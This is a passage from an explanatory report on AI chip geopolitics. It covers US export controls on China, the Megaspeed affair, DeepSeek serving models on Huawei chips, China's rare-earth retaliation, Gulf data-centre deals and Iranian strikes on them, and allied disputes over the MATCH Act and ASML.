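| 12 November 2026 | He resigns from Nvidia |

China's government calls the spying allegation a groundless smear, and no court has ruled on it. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their joint statement of 16 November. Observer reported after the resignation that nobody had accused Jensen Huang or Nvidia of illegal sales. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump intervened.

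The affair matters for export controls mainly because the government acted so slowly. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List only 17 months after the inspection, on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. In the meantime, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision, according to a New York Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed.

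Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. If so, the government held back for diplomatic reasons, and more inspectors would not have solved the problem. Investigators may eventually clear Megaspeed, but they had doubts about the company, one of Asia's largest chip buyers, for two years without deciding whether it should be allowed to buy chips.

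### Can Chinese chips do the work?

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, along with data from its live service. Users typically wait 277 milliseconds for a reply to begin, compared with 205 on a rival chip. At off-peak prices each Ascend brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, about 37 percent of what the rival chip brings in, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips or their electricity cost, so it is not possible to tell from these figures which chip is the better buy.

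The Ascend performs better than its peak speed suggests. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts that speed at only 17 percent of that of the GB200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But to write each word of a reply, a chip has to fetch large parts of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and the Ascend's memory is half as fast as the GB200's. Reading a long prompt takes more arithmetic, and the Nvidia chip does it three times as fast. Training also takes a lot of arithmetic.

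DeepSeek's results are strong evidence that China can serve a popular model on its own chips, but making enough of them is a harder problem. If all 750,000 of the chips Huawei hopes to make this year earned 37 percent as much as a Blackwell, they would be equivalent to about 280,000 Blackwells. American companies are producing the equivalent of nearly seven million.

Strong models can also be trained on Chinese chips. In May 2025 Huawei described how it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on 6,000 Ascend chips, and reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1, then four months old. A commentator in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* confused training with inference, presenting DeepSeek's December release as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips" when the software only runs finished models.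 According to Anthropic, American officials say DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned Nvidia chips.

Both sides of the argument can cite Nvidia's accounts. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* quotes a passage from Nvidia's latest annual filing in which the company says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Yet customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, or 8 percent of Nvidia's revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026. Both can be true, because Nvidia also makes chips for games and cars, and a customer's headquarters do not show where it uses its chips or whether it resells them. The $7.9 billion therefore does not prove smuggling, but it does show that Nvidia still has a large financial interest in Chinese customers.

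### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that by withholding chips, the United States has pushed China to build a chip industry it would otherwise have neglected. Castro (2026) writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that AI companies plan data centres years ahead and cannot rely on a supplier that Washington may cut off, so they turn to Huawei. Huawei's sales pay for better chips, and programmers then write software for those chips, which makes it harder for Nvidia to return. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate donors.

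China's state spending is a partial test of whether the controls caused its push for self-sufficiency. If they did, spending should have jumped after October 2022. The national chip investment fund has raised money three times.

| Round | Capital | Increase over the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | 69% |

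The 2024 round was as large as the first two together, but spending was already rising before the controls. So were China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. According to SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, they more than doubled from $13.5 billion in 2019 to $29.6 billion in 2021, then rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $49.6 billion in 2024. Purchases thus grew faster before the controls than after them, even though some of the later buying was stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules. The earlier period was not entirely free of restrictions, because Washington had limited sales to Huawei in May 2019. But the first fund, and the "Made in China 2025" plan that followed it, came years before any of these restrictions.

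The controls seem to have changed Chinese customers' behaviour more than the state's. Before them, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI chip market, even though Beijing subsidised Nvidia's rivals. Now CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will have half the market in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The critics are probably right that this would have happened more slowly if Chinese companies could have kept buying Nvidia's best products. But Huawei's AI chip business is still small compared with Nvidia, which takes in $12 billion about every 11 days.

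Part of China's present chip shortage is Beijing's own choice, so export controls don't explain all of it. SCMP's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice* (2026) reports that Beijing discouraged imports of the H20 and then kept out the more powerful H200. Jordamøn describes a stalemate in which Washington required the H200s to stay inside China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only abroad. The United States had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May, most of them presumably H200s. An H200 is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950PR, so these chips would have added more than twice as much compute as Huawei's whole production target for the year.

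Critics of the controls reply that Beijing made this choice because it had learned from years of reversals not to trust American supply. Supporters see the choice as proof that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Events since 2022 can't settle this disagreement, but they do suggest that relaxing the rules now would not win back the Chinese market Nvidia once had.

Both sides could agree on most of these facts and still disagree about policy, because they care about different periods. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive will want to block those sales, even if that means a stronger Huawei in 2035, while someone who expects the contest to last decades has more reason to worry about Huawei. Controls on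 chipmaking machines are easier for either of them to defend than controls on chips, because they slow Huawei's production as well as limiting what China can buy.

Other critics doubt that the controls can work well. In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Triolo thinks they remain an important tool but have become too complicated, and that officials struggle to define an "advanced" chip because the industry changes so fast. He wants clearer definitions, limits that officials update as technology improves, and closer coordination. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control and recommends adding other controls, including limits on who can use the most powerful models.

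In *The Ring of Global Compute* (2026), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Jessica Liao compares the Chinese market to Tolkien's ring, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang found almost impossible to take off once he had put it on. If she is right, selling chips to China creates dependence in both directions, with China relying on America and Nvidia, America's most valuable chip company, relying on China.

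Scarcity has also made Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek trained on H800 chips, a weakened version of the H100, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication and make up for the slow links between them. Such workarounds have not cancelled out the controls. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project says developers at the frontier need both efficiency and computing power. James Sanders of CNAS expects China to remain a "fast follower" for as long as the United States has far more compute. American companies can also adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them on more chips.

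### China's mineral restrictions

China has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and disk drives. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radar and some chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America.

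The ban cost the American economy as a whole little. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt to Chinese gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Restrictions on rare earths are a more serious threat. After China began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Ford ran out of rare-earth magnets and had to close a Chicago car factory for a week.

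Chinese retaliation has also led the United States to suspend one of its export controls. Ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025, China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export products containing even traces of its rare earths, a rule that closely resembled America's own controls on foreign-made chips. Each side then suspended its measure as part of a trade truce.

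China's Commerce Ministry threatened further countermeasures over the new American chip rules, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

Like US chip controls, China's rare-earth restrictions could lead customers who fear being cut off to look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and until enough of them are running, Beijing can retaliate against each new chip rule by restricting rare-earth exports.

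## Why does the United States build AI data centres in the Gulf monarchies?

American companies build AI data centres in the Gulf because they can get electricity and permits quickly there, and because Gulf governments have money to invest. The Trump administration encourages them, partly to stop the region from relying on Chinese technology. The two main partners, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, score almost as low as China on V-Dem's democracy index, so these partnerships are hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a contest between democracies and autocracies.

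### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries and found that a new data centre would be worth most in the UAE, although they want democracies to host most of the world's AI infrastructure. They modelled the same 100 MW site in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they estimated the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, as well as the time to power, which is the time from a project's approval until its first chips are running. They assumed the owner rents out Nvidia GB200 chips for $10 an hour at first, keeps them busy 70 percent of the time and replaces them every four years.

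They then calculated what the site is worth over its life:

value = sum of (cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06^t) + (8 × average yearly earnings ÷ 1.06^T)

The sum covers twelve years of operation. The last term is a rough estimate of the site's value when those years end, in year T. Dividing by 1.06 for each year of waiting reflects the 6 percent a year, after inflation, that large technology companies pay for capital.

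An American site is worth about $10 billion by this method. The table shows how much of that the owner would lose in different circumstances, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

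Doubling the electricity price would cost a data centre less money than opening a year late, because electricity costs less than 5 percent of the site's revenue. Chips are by far the largest expense, and they cost about the same everywhere.

A full site earns nearly $200 million a month, but a year's delay costs its owner much less than a year's income, because the owner still gets all the income a year later and also buys the chips a year later. At a 6 percent cost of capital, delaying a $10 billion project by a year reduces its value by 10 − 10/1.06, or about $0.57 billion, which is almost exactly the loss in the table. The result therefore depends mainly on the cost of capital. A company that paid 10 percent would lose about 9 percent of the project's value. The calculation leaves out what an AI developer might lose by having fewer chips than its rivals for a year, which could matter more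 to OpenAI than the rent.

### Is the UAE really the best place to build?

| Country | Time to power |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 months |
| United States | 24 months |
| United Kingdom | 34 months |
| South Korea | 40 months |
| Germany | 42 months |

The UAE can build data centres quickly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve them first. American developers have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners, although many avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. The fastest American projects take less time than the average Emirati one. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 to 16 months to start running its first chips, depending on the estimate.

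In the resulting ranking, the UAE is 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. Fairly small changes in speed would reorder the list:

| Change in a typical project | Effect on that country's rank |
|---|---|
| United States nine months faster | Second to first |
| United States one year slower | Second to fifth |
| India one year faster | Fifth to second |
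| UAE 18 months slower | First to fourth |

The timelines are judgements based on finished and announced projects, and they leave out the time spent finding land and getting permission to use it. A two-month difference between the UAE and the United States is too small to mean much. Revenue is an even bigger source of uncertainty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a site earns the same everywhere, but in their model 5 percent more revenue adds 8.5 percent to its value. An American site that could charge just over 2 percent more than an Emirati one would therefore be worth as much. They found that cloud prices for an older generation of chips varied within a band of about 10 percent across most of the ten countries.

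The model is good evidence that Germany's slow grid connections discourage investment, but weak evidence that Abu Dhabi is a better site than Texas. The Gulf's electricity supply also limits how many data centres it can host. The UAE plans a 5 GW campus that, running constantly, would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 percent of the electricity that the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

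### What have the two sides agreed?

The partnership began before Trump's second term. In 2024 the Biden administration supported a deal between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. Trump went much further in May 2025, when he announced the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi during a visit to the region. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate its data centres. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

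The first big project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) puts the cost of the whole campus at more than $30 billion. That would pay for less than 1 GW at the price of Colossus 2, so the figure probably covers only the first stage or leaves out most of the chips.

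Chips were slow to arrive. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which shares two authors with the Carnegie model, reports that the department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and attached strict security and reporting conditions. By July 2026, only a first batch had reached G42.

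| Project or approval | Size | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | Planned in stages |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | Satellite images suggested progress in August 2026 |
| Chips for G42 | 35,000 | First batch delivered; no licence needed since July 2026 |
| Chips for Humain | 35,000 | At least some delivered in December 2025 |
| Humain's project with Nvidia | 84 MW | Announced in October 2026 |
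| Humain's overall target | More than 6 GW by 2034 | Mostly unbuilt |

The July rule that moved the UAE into the same export group as NATO allies removed the main legal obstacle for some buyers of advanced chips. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that the licence exemption covers only recipients that BIS, the US export control agency, has approved by name. Press reports often wrongly described the chips as licence-free for the whole country. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved recipients as the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

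The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences.

### The case for the Gulf deals

The commercial argument is that companies can build data centres faster in the Gulf than in the United States, where local opposition to them is growing. The Gulf is also well placed to serve customers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. But it is too far from East Asia and Australia for uses that need instant replies, and data centres there cannot satisfy governments elsewhere that want their data kept in their own countries.

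Supporters of the deals also point to the Gulf's money. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. This capital matters most to companies like OpenAI, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their own construction. It could also come from democracies. Norway's government pension fund is twice as large as the Saudi Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain. Gulf investors also fund projects outside the United States. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, is backing a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral.

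American Security Project, a Washington think tank, makes the strategic argument that strict export controls gave up influence over the Middle East's AI industry to China, which could use Chinese systems there for surveillance. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also supports using the deals, but for a nearly opposite reason, arguing that the United States can demand concessions because only it can supply the best chips in large numbers.

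Lawfare's point weakens the case for generous terms. Huawei produces about 1 percent as much AI computing power as American designers, so the UAE could not have filled a 5 GW campus with Chinese chips. But China can sell the Gulf cheaper products such as cameras and ordinary cloud services, and American chips have not replaced them. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were present in the UAE. Just Security finds that the UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia in return for the July rule.

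The administration may have had other reasons for being generous. The UAE supported the United States in the war with Iran. Before the first large chip approvals, the UAE's national security adviser also bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing makes the approvals harder to defend as a decision about security alone, though it does not show that the purchase influenced them.

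### The case against them

Critics worry first that the United States could come to depend on the Gulf monarchies for computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosting AI to producing oil, and think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing capacity would give a country significant leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. AI data centres will probably use more than 100 GW by 2030, so a finished 5 GW campus could account for up to 5 percent of the total. The UAE would also depend on the United States, because it would need new American chips every few years. In a short crisis, however, the UAE could cut off the electricity at once, whereas an American embargo would take years to have its full effect.

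Chips or computing power might also reach China. A source told Reuters that investigators had traced organised smuggling to China through several countries, including the UAE. BIS says that the UAE has its own export controls and that an American export control officer works there. But according to Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the international agreements for coordinating such controls.

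Chinese companies could also rent chips in the UAE without moving them. Just Security warned in August that the July rule had removed the existing limits on this, because they were licence conditions. The November rule on remote access appears to have restored a limit. Under the July rule, approved companies must still obey Part 744 of the export regulations, which, according to Legal 500, includes the new remote-access requirement. G42 would therefore need a licence for new chips if it knew that the data centre would rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies. Neither rule does much to stop someone from stealing a model's weights from a server in Abu Dhabi.

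A third objection is that the deals strengthen repressive governments. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports that critics fear the deals will help regimes with a "blatant disregard for democratic values". Surveillance requires few chips. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for China, about 640 H100s could run a language model that assessed each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents ten times a day, so limiting the country to 35,000 chips would not prevent this. Conditions on how the government uses AI might do more, but the July rule exempts Emirati government agencies from licences for these chips.

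Those agencies include the armed forces. BIS wants to equip them better to support American interests in the region, as they have done against Iran. But the UAE also pursues interests of its own. In January 2024 a United Nations panel said there were credible reports that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies arming the group.

These objections matter more if the aim is to make AI serve democracy than if it is American dominance, because Washington has given a repressive government more power without asking for political change. As a compromise, Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that the United States work with the Gulf without relying on it, and build more data centres in democracies.

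### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The war with Iran turned the Gulf's data centres into targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later released a video threatening Stargate UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in August, according to Just Security.

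A June agreement to end the war did not hold. Trump suspended the ceasefire on 8 July after an attack on a commercial ship and American strikes on Iran, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Just Security treats the strike as a fact, but according to *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026), nobody had independently verified the claim, and neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented that day.

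Phillips-Robins and colleagues added the war to their model in two ways:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra construction time | none | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | none | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | none | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE's value compared with the United States | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

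Even the short war removes the UAE's advantage, mostly because of the delay. In the long war, the UAE falls to sixth place. The war also makes it harder to recruit engineers, which is a serious problem because the UAE educated only about 15 percent of its AI workforce.

These scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to 5 percent of the insured value, which is five times the rate in the long-war scenario. If that is a yearly premium, fully insuring a $3.8 billion, 100 MW site would cost $190 million a year, about a month's revenue. Prices presumably fall when fighting stops, and a company as rich as Amazon can carry some of the risk itself. But lenders might refuse to finance a smaller developer's site if it is uninsured.

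The scenarios also leave out an attack on a finished data centre, which is more expensive than a construction delay because the owner has already bought the chips. If a strike shut a 100 MW AI site for five months, the owner would lose nearly $1 billion in revenue while the chips lost value.

### What it means for a data centre to be a target

An attacker can disable a large data centre without destroying its chips. The centre depends on a few transformers and rows of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors, and replacing a large transformer can take more than two years. Owners can build walls, keep spare parts and pay for air defences, but each adds to the cost of a site that investors chose partly because building there was cheap and quick.

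Cloud companies normally protect customers by storing copies of their data in several buildings some distance apart. This works well against a fire or a power cut. But repeated attacks on a small area can disable the backups too, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). Copies in another country are safer, and Amazon's customers moved work elsewhere. But a copy of an AI model is useless without spare chips to run it on, and some customers chose a local data centre because the law requires them to keep their data in the country.

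Military customers increase the risk to a data centre's other customers. Under the laws of war, an attacker may strike a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Amazon's Bahrain site served banks, government agencies and energy companies, and outsiders usually cannot tell which customers are using which machines. A country that lets its armed forces share a commercial data centre therefore gives an enemy a better legal argument for attacking it. In the statement that AzerNEWS quotes, Iran described the July strike as retaliation for American attacks on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant and did not make that legal argument.

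The data centres gave Iran American property to attack without reaching the United States. The strikes therefore count against one hope behind the Gulf's investment, that hosting American AI would give Washington a stronger reason to defend the Gulf monarchies. Some analysts expected this, and it may still prove true. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Washington spent heavily to bring chip production home from Taiwan, which is also at risk of conflict, and warn against moving data centres into another danger zone.

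### Trump's threat to stop building abroad

On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres in other countries, then immediately said that they could, but would pay "a tremendous tax" (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He admitted that he had not yet told his officials.

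Trump said he wanted the data centres and their jobs at home, and that "China will take all of them" if companies built abroad. He singled out a project in Finland, which TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* identifies as Google's $15 billion plan. Finland ranks third in the Carnegie model. It is also a democracy and a NATO ally, so it is hard to see how China would take a Google site there. The US government had also tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips abroad four days before Trump spoke.

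No policy had followed by 26 November, when The National still described the plan as a threat. In a summary of the briefing, the White House repeated the promise to stop overseas construction but did not explain how it would work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that only Congress can impose taxes and that Trump did not name any existing power he meant to use. Democrats will control Congress from January.

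A ban would also conflict with Trump's Gulf policy. In July his administration exempted eight American companies from chip licences in the UAE so that they could build there. Keeping their projects in the United States would also be difficult, since American voters voted against data centres in nearly all of November's local ballots on them.

Some people in the Gulf see an opportunity. David Bach, the president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy was a risk but could attract companies looking for a more stable place to build. The head of Strataphy, a Saudi cooling company, said that restrictions on its American competitors would be "fantastic news". A tax on American builders would not stop Emirati companies from buying American chips, so the chips could still end up in the Emirates, but under Emirati ownership, where Washington would have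 less control over them. If G42 becomes an American company by April to keep its access to chips, Trump's tax might apply to the data centres it builds abroad.

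## Can allied governments coordinate on chips and data centres?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated their restrictions on chipmaking machines since 2023, although their rules still differ. On data centres, allied governments have signed several declarations but built little together. No country holds the whole AI supply chain, so how well each government's restrictions work depends on what the others allow. Coordination is difficult because restrictions cost some countries far more than others, governments disagree about how dangerous China is, and many American allies now also distrust the United States.

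### One seller's restraint, another's sale

The MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China's technological development without help from countries that make memory chips and chipmaking machines, such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* adds Taiwan to the list, along with Germany, where companies make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines.

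Suppose two countries, A and B, make the same machine. Chinese factories want ten a year, and each sale earns $100 million in profit. Each government expects to spend an extra $600 million a year on defence if China gets the machines. If both countries sell, they share the orders equally.

| | B refuses to sell | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to sell | A: 0; B: 0 | A: −$600m; B: +$400m |
| A sells | A: +$400m; B: −$600m | A: −$100m; B: −$100m |

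A and B would both rather refuse together than sell together. But each does better by selling, whatever the other does. Unless they make an agreement and each can check that the other is keeping it, both sell and both lose $100 million.

Now suppose B thinks the harm to its security is only $300 million. It gains $200 million when both sell, so it has no reason to want an agreement. A could offer to pay B, but B would want at least $200 million and the agreement is worth only $100 million to A, so A may turn to threats instead.

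The example fits the machines that etch silicon or coat it with thin layers, because American companies such as Applied Materials compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron to sell them. It fits lithography less well, because no American company makes the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells. A ban on those machines costs the Netherlands sales without costing the United States any lithography sales.

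During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. It worked fairly well because its members all feared the Soviet Union, but companies still cheated. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviets equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and makes decisions by consensus. CSIS considers the multilateral system too slow and inflexible for the controls Washington wants to place on China, which is why American officials negotiate with a few suppliers at a time.

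### How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chipmaking machines

In October 2022 the United States barred its toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories without a licence and stopped Americans from helping to run them. The toolmakers worried that foreign rivals would take the business they lost. Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it, and each government then wrote its own rules.

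| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's newer immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States claims authority over some older ASML models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of those models |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its rules to more foreign-made tools but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |

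Chinese factories make Huawei's AI chips with immersion machines, an older type that shines deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water.

The Japanese rules require a licence for every destination except 42 trusted partners. Because they do not single out China, Tokyo could present them as ordinary security policy, but Beijing still objected.

The allied rules came nine to eleven months after the American ones, which gave Chinese factories time to buy machines they expected to lose access to. The allied rules also restricted servicing less than the American rules did, and a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers for as long as it runs. Manufacturing Dive reports that such differences have let Chinese buyers get equipment and services from allied countries that American firms may not sell. Some American companies have also broken the rules,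 and the Commerce Department fined Applied Materials, among others, in the months before April 2026.

In December 2024, Washington rewarded governments that had adopted similar controls by exempting them from its own. This also showed its leverage over governments that had not. South Korea, for example, had no comparable controls and got no exemption.

### The Match Act

The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in April, would turn that implied threat into a deadline. It would direct American officials to start negotiating at once for allies to adopt countrywide controls on the most important machines, or measures with the same practical effect. They would also seek a ban on supplying or servicing equipment at designated Chinese factories. The bill would cover immersion lithography and name five Chinese companies in law, according to Tom's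 Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version would give allies 150 days to agree, with a possible 90-day extension. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself. It could use the foreign direct product rule because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources from San Diego. If Donald Trump signed the bill at the end of December, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extended one in late August.

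The bill is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the measure would no longer ban foreign companies from servicing restricted machines, but would require them to get American permission. How much the change helps ASML depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants.

The sponsors' argument resembles the two-seller example. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts said that American rules are stricter than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answers that Europe's controls work and "there is no leakage". Both can be right, because companies that sell what Dutch law allows are not evading it, even if American law would forbid the same sale. The dispute is about how strict the rules should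 be and who decides.

The costs would fall unevenly. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, which would be most of what the company sells in China. Zhang reports that China's share of ASML's sales was 29.1 percent in 2025 and should fall to about 20 percent in 2026, but the company would still lose a great deal. The Netherlands also has reason to fear retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers on several continents ran short of chips.

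Dutch politicians have fought the bill with unusual energy:

- In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.
- A week later Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that he was working to stop it.
- In early December members of parliament wrote to Congress that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports.
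- Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

Jetten also plans to raise the bill at the G20 summit in Miami this month. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, quotes Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said all EU instruments remained available. He may have meant the EU's anti-coercion law, which allows trade penalties against countries that use economic pressure to change European policy. The EU passed it in 2023 mainly with China in mind.

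ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, makes the familiar argument that restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in opposing restrictions, but the argument has some force, because the Netherlands can threaten to withdraw ASML's service engineers only while Chinese factories depend on them.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main coalition is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline* (2026).

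Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Washington is therefore also asking governments that joined Pax Silica for secure mineral supplies to take its side on how to regulate AI.

On 15 November ten participants signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The declaration describes the technologies and infrastructure the signatories want to protect and proposes five working groups. It stresses cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government's export rules stay unchanged. It does not solve the problem in the two-seller example, because no signatory gives up a sale.

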